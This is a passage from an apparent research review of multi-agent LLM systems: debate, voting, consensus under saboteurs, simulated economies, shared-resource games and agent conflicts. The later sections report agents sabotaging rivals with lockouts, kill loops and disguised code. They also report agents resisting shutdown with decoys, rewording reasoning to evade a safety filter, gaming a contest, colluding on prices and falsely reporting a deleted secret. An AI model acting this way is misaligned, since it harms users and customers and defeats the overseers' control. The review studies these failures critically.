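|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Mistral | MMLU | 82.6% | 65.8% | 58.8% |
| Two Llama | MMLU | 82.6% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| One Llama, one Mistral | MMLU | 82.6% | 57.8% | 63.4% |
| Two Llama | GSM8K | 93.2% | 88.4% | 92.8% |

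In three of these four cases, debate recovered part of the performance lost in the vote. The team nearly matched its expert in school mathematics, perhaps because an agent can follow another's calculation and find the mistake. But across all three tests, no team with a single GPT-4o mini agent did as well as that agent alone, before or after debate. Debate's gains in mixed teams can therefore be misleading if debate is compared only with a vote among the same agents.

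A weighted vote can keep the expert from being outvoted. For independent voters on a yes-no question, the best weight for an agent that is right with probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The 90% agent gets a weight of about 2.2 and each 60% agent about 0.4, so the expert outvotes the other two together. The group is then right 90% of the time, which is no better than using the expert alone.

Developers often don't know each agent's accuracy on a new task, so some systems use the agents' own confidence instead. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment that compared an ordinary vote with votes weighted by stated confidence and by calibrated confidence. The calibrated version did slightly better than the other two. Stated confidence is a poor guide because agents tend to grow more confident during a debate even when they are wrong, according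 to *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*.

### Where deliberation breaks down

That study, from October 2026, examines how debates go wrong from round to round. Groups of mostly three to seven agents, running on open-weight models, worked on programming tasks and on questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other fields. The debates usually lasted at most five rounds, and a moderator chose an answer if the agents had not agreed by then. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers built a taxonomy from the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round, then compared failed debates with 500 successful ones on the non-programming tasks.

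| Type of error | Example | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Agents keep a wrong interpretation after a correction | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | Agents agree before they have checked the answer | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | A moderator or supervisor fails to guide the group | 14% | 53% |
| Tools and evidence | Agents ignore a tool's result | 39% | 38% |
| Reasoning | An agent misreads the question | 35% | 35% |
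| Communication | Weak reasoning goes unchallenged | 35% | 18% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, but agents in the successful ones corrected them. Some of the gap in the recovery row follows from the definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer counts as not having recovered. The model that labelled failed debates also had access to the outcome, while the model that labelled successful debates did not. This may be why minor communication errors appear more often in the successes. The researchers therefore interpret only large differences. For example, agents kept a wrong framing of the question in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones.

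New errors peaked in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. Agents that agreed too early were more likely to later ignore a tool's result or a correction. The researchers trained a small program to predict this early agreement one round ahead, using only changes in the agents' answers and stated confidence. It classified 66% of debates correctly, a modest improvement on the 56% achieved by never giving a warning. The researchers did not test whether acting on the warnings improves the answers.

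The researchers conclude that debate tends to preserve the majority's view. Wrong majorities stayed wrong about twice as often as they recovered. A correct minority failed to change the outcome in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%. But discussion looks better in the same data when one compares the group's answers before and after it.

| Test | Majority went from wrong to right | Majority went from right to wrong |
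|---|---|---|
| Medicine (MedQA) | 56.2% | 0.4% |
| Linked facts (HotpotQA) | 24.9% | 4.8% |
| Linked facts (MuSiQue) | 16.3% | 1.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 13.2% | 1.4% |
| Finance (FinQA) | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Ethics | 3.3% | 12.3% |
| Overall | 20.7% | 3.6% |

Overall, the initial majority was right in 38.7% of debates and the final answer in 55.8%. This is hard to reconcile with Choi and colleagues' finding that discussion adds nothing. One likely reason for the difference is that many of these agents could gather and check evidence between rounds by looking up texts or using a calculator. Groups did worse after discussion only on ethical questions, where there is little to look up or calculate. However, the table may overstate the benefit if groups that started without a clear majority were counted as wrong.

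Access to evidence also had the largest effect when the researchers changed one feature at a time. Letting agents retrieve relevant texts cut the failure rate on the two tests of linked facts from 74.6% to 36.4%. Retrieval would presumably help a single agent too, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain depends on having a group. Increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often overruled a correct minority.

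### Groups that reach no agreement

A vote always produces a result, but some tasks require the agents themselves to settle on one value, such as a meeting time or a version of a file. Any shared choice will do, so agreement is a separate problem from accuracy. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested agreement with a game in which each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposes a number with a reason, reads the other proposals, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeed if they all end with the same number and at least one of them started with it.

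Even when all the agents were honest, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in valid agreement. The success rate was 67.4% with Qwen3 14B, compared with 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3 8B. The success rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. Most failed games ran out of time.

A simple program would solve the honest version immediately by having every agent adopt the lowest number from the first round, since they all see the same proposals. The agents could suggest such a rule in their messages, but each also had to expect the others to follow it. Identical models often make identical choices, as the coding agents with the same branch name did, but here each agent began with a different number.

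Half of the honest games included a warning that some agents might be malicious, and the warning alone made agreement harder. With Qwen3 14B, agents reached valid agreement in 59.1% of games with the warning and 75.4% of games without it, and games without it took about half as long. Agents that suspect others may wait for more evidence before they vote to stop.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four agents with instructions to prevent agreement to a group of eight honest ones. Computer scientists use the term "Byzantine" for components that may behave arbitrarily or deceptively. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the success rate, mostly by delaying agreement until time ran out. The Byzantine agents rarely got the group to settle on an invalid number. However, each had to send the same message to everyone, while a faulty agent in a real system could send 10 to one agent and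 40 to another.

The instructions may have caused part of the failure. In one line, honest agents could win only if all agents proposed the same number, while in another, only the honest agents had to match. An agent that followed the stricter line would keep waiting for a saboteur to propose the same number. The experiment also used only two small models from one family, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would perform.

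Classical theory shows that honest components can reach agreement if the total number of components is at least 3*B* + 1, where *B* is the number of Byzantine ones. A group with eight honest agents meets this condition with three saboteurs (11 ≥ 10) but not with four (12 < 13). *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) confirms that groups of language models can fail even with far fewer saboteurs than the limit allows. The theory guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, but agents following a prompt don't necessarily carry it out.

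The researchers therefore placed a filter from classical control theory around each agent. Such filters typically discard the most extreme values an agent receives, so a few saboteurs cannot pull it far from the rest. The filter restored agreement in groups where every agent could communicate with every other. A local version improved agreement in sparser networks that met the theory's conditions on who is connected to whom. As with the file locks in the coding swarms, the rule worked better when software applied it than when agents had to follow it themselves.

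### Mixed models, verifiers and redundant execution

Groups work best when their members have similar ability but make different mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites a 2024 forecasting study in which the combined forecasts of twelve language models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from those of a crowd of 925 people. This supports combining different models, but not necessarily having them debate.

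Assigning different roles to copies of one model is a weaker form of diversity. When Choi and colleagues gave Qwen agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and a vote scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. In school mathematics, with roles such as lawyer and economist, the vote scored 93.7% and the best debate scored 89.0%.

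Some evidence also supports debate in which agents criticise each other's work. Patel and colleagues cite ICE, a method in which three models do this until they agree on an answer. It raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, from 46.9% to 68.2%. This gain over the starting score doesn't show whether ICE would outperform a simple vote using the same number of tokens. Where a reliable test exists, a separate verifier can outperform both debate and voting because it can accept one right answer even when the other four are wrong.

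Patel and colleagues' own system uses redundant execution, which means having several agents do the same job independently. It works in four steps:

1. A planning agent divides the task into small steps, each with one correct result.
2. Five agents, on models from different companies, carry out each step separately.
3. Software groups answers with similar meanings, such as "$5M" and "$5,000,000", and counts the votes.
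4. If the largest group has less than 60% of the votes, the system adds more agents, up to a total of 13. Otherwise, a model picks the best answer from that group.

Voting suits tasks divided into small steps, because short answers are easy to compare and agents can outvote a mistake before the next step builds on it. Patel and colleagues at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, report that five agents reduced the error rate per step from 5% to 0.11% on financial documents, customer support and contracts. With up to 13 agents, they report 3.4 errors per million steps, the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing. They also report 80% lower costs, because they use cheap models.

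The reported error rates are hard to reconcile with the correlations in the same paper. Five agents that err independently 5% of the time would produce a wrong majority in about 0.12% of steps, close to the reported 0.11%. With the measured correlation of 0.08, the paper's formula for correlated errors gives about 0.5%. Under that formula, the error rate can't fall below 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, however many agents vote. The formula is an upper bound and treats correlated errors as all-or-nothing, so the true rate could be lower. But a rate of 3.4 per million would require the agents to share almost no mistakes.

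Another risk in step 3 is that software that groups answers by similarity may put "$5M" and "$6M" together, much as MemClaw's filter treated corrections as duplicates. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that voting can't remove errors that all the agents share. In their tests, voting failed when a task was ambiguous or required specialist knowledge that none of the agents had.

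## Simulated markets and towns

Nobody assigns a common task to the agents in a market or town. Each agent pursues its own goals, and choices that make sense individually can produce a bad result for the group. Researchers study such groups in simulations, where they can change one condition and rerun the same simulation.

### A town economy with 100 agents

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 100 agents running on the model Qwen3.8-27B. The town has 762 businesses at their real locations, with 3,981 items on their menus. Each agent has a wallet and a bank balance, and sees only what is within 80 metres. It has 19 tools for actions such as walking, buying food, working a shift, paying another agent or inviting one to talk. Some agents own a business and can set its prices and wages.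 Agents can also write memories, search them and reflect on them. The software logs every payment, including money that enters or leaves the town.

The researchers varied tourist arrivals from 0.5 to 6 per simulated hour to see how the town responded to demand. Each run lasted two simulated weeks.

| | 0.5 tourists per hour | 6 tourists per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
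| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | No significant difference |

The whole rise in revenue came from more businesses making sales and each selling more (1.50 × 3.07 ≈ 4.6). In a textbook economy, the owner of a crowded café would raise prices or pay more to attract staff, and the staff would spend some of the money elsewhere. Here, wages and prices hardly changed, so the share of revenue spent on wages fell from 90% to 20%. These figures compare separate runs with steady numbers of tourists, although the paper calls the change in demand a shock. In another set of runs, tourist numbers rose about 14-fold for a few days and then fell back.

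Money given directly to agents didn't circulate either. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random, when the median agent owned about 24,000. Thirteen simulated days later, the recipients still held 96.7% of the grant. On average, they spent 200 rupees more on purchases than the other agents did, or 4% of the grant, a difference that was not distinguishable from zero. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, though studies often track their spending over months rather than two weeks.

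### Agents, prompts or market rules

The market rules explain at least part of this rigidity. There were only 100 agents for 762 businesses, so if each owner had just one business, at least 662 had no agent who could change their prices. The agents changed about 12 prices per run. A hundred average menus hold roughly 540 items, so the owners may have changed 2% or more of the prices they controlled, which is still a small share but several times the reported one.

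The rules also gave owners little reason to raise wages. In a real café, more customers mean more work, but Regmi and colleagues note that the rules linked neither part of the revenue increase to wages or prices. They acknowledge that, without an incentive to adjust either, the rules of such a system concentrate gains in businesses, however capable the model is.

Bargaining would have been difficult too. About 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limited how many conversations could happen at once. The agents kept sending invitations despite thousands of error messages that explained the problem.

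But the agents also contributed to the rigidity. Owners could change prices at any time, yet they used the pricing tool only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool calls. When the researchers replaced Qwen with gpt-oss-20b, all the outcomes they compared changed, and median wealth fell by 22.9%. Those outcomes didn't include wages or prices, so the comparison doesn't show whether another model would have passed more of the gains on to workers. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but with only six matched pairs of runs, the test could have missed a modest effect.

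To test the remaining explanation, the researchers suggest changing the prompt to remind owners that they can raise wages when demand is high, but they haven't run this test. They say their conclusion would not hold if the reminder alone restored the link between revenue and wages.

By contrast, *SimCity* (2025) uses LLM agents to simulate households, firms, a central bank and a government, and reproduces several well-known economic patterns. LLM agents therefore don't make an economy rigid under every set of rules. But the two simulations differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which rule matters.

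### A shared lake

GovSim, the shared-resource benchmark from 2024, tests whether agents can restrain themselves without a manager. In the fishing version by Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. If the lake holds *h* tons and the agents take *H*, the next month starts with

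min(100, 2(*h* − *H*)).

The resource collapses when fewer than 5 tons remain. From a full lake, the five agents can each take 10 tons a month forever. If each takes 12, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, which is too little for everyone to take 12 again in the third month.

With GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, adding a greedy newcomer cut the share of runs that lasted 12 months from 53.3% to 33.3%. Discussion among agents reduced overuse by 21% compared with tests without it. A prompt that told agents what would happen if everyone took too much also made the resource last longer. However, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) shows that this prompt also stated the sustainable limit, so agents no longer had to calculate it.

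Newer models do better when fish are plentiful. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the fishing simulation where each agent needs seven units of fish per round. An agent that can't cover this from its catch or savings drops out permanently. In some runs, the agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them.

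| Capacity of the lake | Fish and at least one agent lasted 12 rounds: without laws | With laws | Also, nobody starved: without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 72.5% | 85.0% | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 20.0% | 22.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 20.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 2.5% |

Even when there were enough fish for everyone, someone starved or the lake collapsed in nearly half of the runs without laws. Laws appeared to help there, but the improvement was not significant after correction for the six comparisons. In the poorest lake, the catch alone could not feed all five agents, so the results there are weaker evidence of failed coordination. The agents often proposed laws to remove members, which would have reduced demand, but they usually voted against these laws.

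Whether agents preserve a shared resource depends on their incentives as well as the model. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four equal agents shared a pool of money without talking to each other, and GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o preserved it in all five runs. Part of each agent's reward came from what the group left in the pool. Taking one more unit therefore earned an agent 1 point but reduced its share of the remainder by 0.75 points, so the temptation to take more was much weaker than in GovSim. When one agent could act last and take everything that was left, GPT-5 groups failed in all five runs, while GPT-4o groups still succeeded in all of them. Some models that failed, such as GPT-4o mini, could calculate a sustainable amount perfectly when asked, so poor arithmetic did not cause their failures.

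Agents may also overuse a resource because they expect others to do so. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-35B agents in a version of GovSim without communication. With ordinary reasoning, the resource lasted an average of 26.5% of the 12 rounds. Asking the agents to predict each other's actions raised this only to 32.2%, perhaps because an agent that expects the others to take fish has a reason to take them first. Telling each agent instead to work out what the situation required of the group, and its own share of that, raised it to 85.2%.

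### Conventions that nobody chose

Agents can also settle on a common rule without discussing one. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a naming game in groups of 24 agents. Each turn, software pairs two agents at random, and each picks one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five turns but doesn't know it belongs to a larger group.

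In the naming game, agents on three of the four models all used the same letter by round 15, while Llama 2 agents took longer. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. Honest agents in Berdoz and colleagues' number game often failed to agree, but they had to coordinate a vote to stop. Agents in the naming game need only repeat what worked, and each match makes the next one more likely.

In some tests, the groups also favoured one letter even though individual agents had no preference at the start. When Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is consistent with chance. By the third turn they picked M about 56% of the time, and groups tended to settle on it.

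The cause lies in how agents respond to mixed experiences. After playing Q against M and then M against Q, failing both times, an agent picks Q next 45% of the time. If the letters in its history are swapped, it picks M 85% of the time. An agent without a preference would pick M in the second case as often as Q in the first. Each agent is therefore biased, but the bias appears only after it has some history, so developers can't detect it by testing only the agent's first choice.

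Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25% in experiments with people. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48 Llama 3 agents. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker convention even without any agents committed to the other letter. These are old models, and the exact thresholds may not apply to newer ones, but one inflexible or hijacked agent can evidently be enough to change what a group does.

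### Price floors among competing sellers

In a market, the rule that agents share may be a price higher than customers want. In August 2026, Anthropic tested groups of three to eight Claude agents as sellers in a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product compete on price. All paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

If three sellers buy a product for 10, sell it for 15 and divide 30 customers equally, each makes a profit of 50. A seller that lowers its price to 14.99 attracts all the customers and makes 149.70, until the others cut their prices too. Repeated undercutting pushes the price towards 10, which is good for customers. The sellers can avoid this by agreeing on a minimum price.

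Anthropic's sellers colluded on prices by round 3 when they had a private channel. In the first round, one pointed out that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. The private agreement is clear evidence of collusion. The matching on the public board is weaker evidence because ordinary competition would also lead to identical prices, just above 10, and Anthropic doesn't report the level at which the prices matched. The agreement served the goal the sellers had been given, but it harmed customers and could expose the owner of a real business to legal trouble.

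Similarity probably helped the sellers because they had to make the same choice, while agents that divide work have to make different ones. Suppose that two agents choose independently among *K* options and both pick option *k* with probability *p*ₖ. The chance that they choose the same option is

Σ *p*ₖ².

The chance that both agents choose the same option can reach 1, when both are certain to pick it. The chance that they choose differently can't exceed 1 − 1/*K*, which they reach by picking every option with equal probability. With eight options, they choose the same one at least one time in eight.

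Yuan and colleagues tested two copies of Qwen3.5-35B that couldn't communicate. With ordinary reasoning, the pair completed 96.7% of tasks in which both agents had to select the same target at each step, but only 40.7% of those in which they had to select different ones. The tendency to make the same choice, which led 18 coding agents to choose one branch name, can therefore help sellers settle on one price. Anthropic didn't compare identical sellers with mixed ones, so the pricing game doesn't show how much similarity contributed. The sellers' equal costs also made a common price easy to find.

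Similar agents don't always coordinate on what benefits them. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Agents that always act alike would therefore do best to cooperate. Anthropic's agents could communicate and settled on the same strategy, but they all defected at once and lost much of their reward. Anthropic doesn't explain why. Similar agents are more likely to make the same choice, whether that is to set a price floor, defect or flood a shared queue with requests.

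### What simulations show about agents and people

These experiments are better evidence about LLM agents than about people, because LLM agents are the participants. The pricing game shows that agents told only to make a profit can form a cartel. It doesn't show how often they would in a real market, where agents have different owners, instructions and histories. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than its own did. Observations of agents on the open internet, as in the AI Village, have the opposite weakness, because the conditions are real but uncontrolled.

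Small changes to a simulation can also reverse its result. In Rehm's poorest lake, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community to the prompt raised this to 91%, while adding one about self-interest instead lowered it to 2.5%. A single percentage from such an experiment is therefore weak evidence of how an agent with another prompt would act.

Results also depend on how long a simulation runs. After two weeks in the simulated town, the agents' wealth ranking was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26, although the last figure comes from one run. A researcher who stopped after two weeks could have concluded that the ranking was fixed.

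The agents are also flawed as models of people, because a hundred copies of one model are much more alike than a hundred townspeople. Their unspent grants and the wide range of thresholds in the naming game suggest that they don't behave like average people either. Borah cites SimBench, a comparison with 20 sets of human data in which even the strongest models matched people's responses only modestly. Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat their agents as substitutes for human participants.

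Even a close match with human data can be misleading, because language models have been trained on economics textbooks and a simulated economy may reproduce patterns described there. *SimCity* also tests new scenarios and reports coherent predictions, but its simulation wasn't calibrated with real data. A stronger test would be to predict how people will respond to an unfamiliar policy and then compare the prediction with what they do.

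## Three agents with contradictory orders on one server

Unlike sellers in a pricing game, who can harm each other only by cutting prices, agents that share a server can overwrite each other's work, stop each other's programs and lock each other out. In August 2026, Anthropic tested how agents use these powers when their orders conflict.

Each run used three copies of one model in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with agents. Each copy had its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a Python backend, the part of a web service that runs on the server. The researchers told one agent to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

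The agents could carry out at most one of the three orders, because migrating to Rust undoes a migration to Go. Finishing the job is therefore a poor measure of success in this experiment.

### How a run unfolds

The Rust agent might put its version into service and later find a Go program running in its place. Another agent with different orders, an automatic process or an attacker may have replaced it. In the coding swarms, merge conflicts showed that others were at work, but here the agents received no notice that their orders conflicted. All the models quickly assumed that others were deliberately obstructing their work.

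The agents then protected their own versions and sabotaged the others, using increasingly aggressive methods. They disabled other agents' accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised harmful code as someone else's. Some of the harmful code copied itself. An agent that restores its own version also destroys a rival's, so even a defensive step can look like an attack to the other two.

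Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. The last column of the table follows from the contradiction between the orders.

| Ending | What happens | Migrations that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out | One |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to continue | One |
| Truce | All three agree on how to end the conflict | None if all stop, one if they choose a winner |
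| No settlement | The conflict is still open after four hours | None securely |

### Outcomes by model

With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs (117 or 118) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. A reader's commentary, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, cites Anthropic's chart to add that Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces. It also compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview to argue that more intelligent models aren't always better at ending such conflicts.

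The 98% measures how the runs ended, with little information about how the agents behaved before that. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces. Speed is not necessarily a good sign either, because a lockout also ends a conflict quickly. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force sooner.

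A truce also requires all three agents to agree. Every run used copies of one model, so the results don't show how often Mythos 5 would reach a truce with a different model that was less willing to stop.

### Truces that fail the users

In many truces, the agents wrote apologies in commit messages or text files, removed their harmful code, explained the contradiction and asked for a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had "behaved badly". Such truces are a good way to end the conflict, although they come after the sabotage.

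In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest instead. They compared how well the application performed in each language and agreed to keep the winner. In one run, the Rust agent proposed the contest because it expected to win, and described the idea in its reasoning as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and gave up the migrations their users had ordered.

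*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the truce succeeded, but two of the three users lost what they had asked for. Nobody consulted them. Even a fair test of speed could have been the wrong basis for the decision. A company might want TypeScript because its programmers already know it, and would gain little from a slightly faster program in a language none of them can maintain.

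The contest resembles collusion, but the sellers that agreed on a minimum price were at least pursuing profits, as instructed. Anderson thinks it is important to know how readily agents will abandon their own task for one assigned by a group. In these runs, losing a contest was enough to make them do so. But an agent that never yields can keep a conflict going for hours, as the older models often did. Agents therefore need to be able to stop fighting without treating the group's decision as final.

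A good outcome would have taken three steps:

1. The agent notices that the changes may come from someone with different orders, and checks the project's history and the other accounts on the server.
2. It stops changing the server and keeps its own version on its own machine.
3. It reports the contradiction to a person with authority over all three orders, and waits.

The drawback of waiting is that the agents may migrate nothing if nobody replies. But if they stop early enough, the Python backend keeps running, and a person can still choose any of the three languages.

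*The Agents Called a Truce* also recommends controls that the agents can't negotiate away. An orchestrator with real authority could choose one language before the work begins. Workers should not have administrator rights, the software should halt them when they repeatedly overwrite each other, and the user should decide whether the result is acceptable. Removing administrator rights would prevent many of the lockouts, but agents with ordinary permission to update the backend could still replace each other's versions until the software halted them. Anthropic reports no test of these controls, though Cursor's coding swarms also needed rules that the software enforced.

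### Two explanations

Anthropic suggests two reasons why some agents fail to settle such conflicts. First, they don't consistently consider what others are thinking or how they will react. Anthropic blames the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on repeated failure to consider others' goals. The second reason is a drawback of autonomy, since developers want agents to work for hours without supervision but also to stop and defer to a person when their orders are ambiguous.

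The agents' reasoning shows that the first explanation is too broad. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring would mistake it for the TypeScript program. To plan this, the agent had to predict how its rival's software would react, but it apparently didn't ask why the rival was acting as it did.

Understanding the other agents doesn't always prevent conflict. A Mythos Preview agent recognised that a lockout might harm "real colleagues", but still weighed the lockout against an endless fight that would make the server unusable. In the contest, the Rust agent used its understanding of the others to gain an advantage.

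Anderson's reading is closer to the second explanation. He warns that agents may become overeager in pursuing their goals as training becomes more aggressive. Subtler mistakes could then cause conflict even when agents are supposed to cooperate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gives this some support. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that analyses of its internal workings indicate it is aware of the transgression at the time. If that also holds in the migration runs, telling the agent more about its rivals might not prevent the sabotage. But Mythos 5 also reached the most truces, so a tendency to overreach doesn't stop a model from settling a conflict later.

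The design can't separate the two explanations, because the models differ in ability and training as well as in willingness to stop. Two further tests could help, but Anthropic reports neither. To test the first explanation, researchers could tell each agent at the start that the others have different orders. If the sabotage then disappeared, misreading the situation was probably the main cause. To test the second, they could keep the agents uninformed but tell them to ask a person, who would answer their questions, whenever something undoes their work.

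According to the system card, Mythos 5 shows significant rates of awareness that it is being tested, and it doesn't always put this awareness into words. Some of its truces may therefore reflect good behaviour in what it took to be a test. Test awareness could also make an agent sabotage others more freely, if it believes that nobody real will be harmed.

### How artificial the conflict was

Anthropic planted the contradictory orders and gave the agents the powers they used for lockouts. It tested only Claude models and published the results as a blog post without a formal paper or code, as *The Agents Called a Truce* notes. The experiment shows that such conflicts can happen and how they may develop, but the 98% can't be used as an estimate for working systems. The essay adds, plausibly but without data, that contradictory orders and administrator rights rarely occur together in normal use.

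Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but doesn't identify the deployment. A passage from the system card, quoted on the technology forum Hacker News, describes a similar but unplanned conflict. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 agents mathematics problems, and a software fault sometimes started several agents in the same folder. They shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many shut down other agents and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, for example by disguising their programs or launching decoys. Some wrongly assumed that a safety filter was reacting to words in their reasoning, and decided to disguise their wording.

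These agents had no contradictory orders, and they could all have solved their problems if the software had kept them apart. Shared resources and unexplained interruptions can therefore be enough to cause a conflict. However, Anthropic had observed such a conflict only once, and doesn't say whether it inspired the migration experiment.

### Small errors that grew

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied agents under looser conditions, with no contradictory tasks planned in advance. Six agents shared chat servers and could send e-mail. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine and editable memory files, and some had administrator rights. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail. They were looking for examples of what can go wrong, so their cases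 don't show how often such failures happen.

In one case, a researcher who did not own an agent called Ash gave it a password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the e-mail containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting e-mail, so it offered to reset its entire mail setup, and the researcher approved. Ash lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The next day, Ash wrote about the incident on Moltbook, a social network for agents. An agent from outside the laboratory then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password.

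In another case, Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One complained and rejected each remedy as insufficient. Ash first offered to remove his name, then deleted its notes about all the researchers, and finally agreed to leave the chat server. It announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it. When its owner told it that the server belonged to Ash, it immediately agreed to stay on it. Asking a person for help therefore works only if the agent knows who has the authority to decide. The three migration agents would have needed to ask someone with authority over all their users.

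An error can also spread to other agents. A researcher persuaded Ash to store a link to rules for the chat server that the researcher could still edit. He later added an instruction to make other agents shut down, and Ash sent one of them, Flux, a manipulative e-mail to try to get it to do so. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being told to. This was a deliberate attack, unlike the false mailing list in the AI Village, but in both cases an agent passed on a source it hadn't checked.

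The longest case was an exchange between Ash and Flux. A researcher deliberately started it by telling each agent to respond to the other's messages with its thoughts and a further question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, only about 0.2% of what Anthropic's swarm used to look for security flaws. They designed a coordination protocol, and Flux set up a background task to check for new messages indefinitely. The agents were following their instructions, which had no end point, so the case is evidence that agents may not supply a missing stopping rule, and weaker evidence that they run out of control. In a simpler test, Ash watched for changes to its files and stopped on its own after about three minutes.

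In a shorter exchange, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Ash worked out what was happening but didn't intervene, and Flux realized its mistake after about six minutes. Like the migration agents, Flux had come up with a wrong explanation for something unexpected, but it had no rival to fight and did little harm.

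Shapira and colleagues place their agents at the third of six levels of autonomy, where an agent can carry out well-defined tasks by itself. At the next level, it can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. On this scale, the migration agents' problem was more that they lacked this ability than that they had too much autonomy. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* often asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently, but Ash reset its mail setup without consulting its owner.

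## Agents that coordinated without permission in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another, organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the agents wrote to each other and how they reasoned. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work with METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations.

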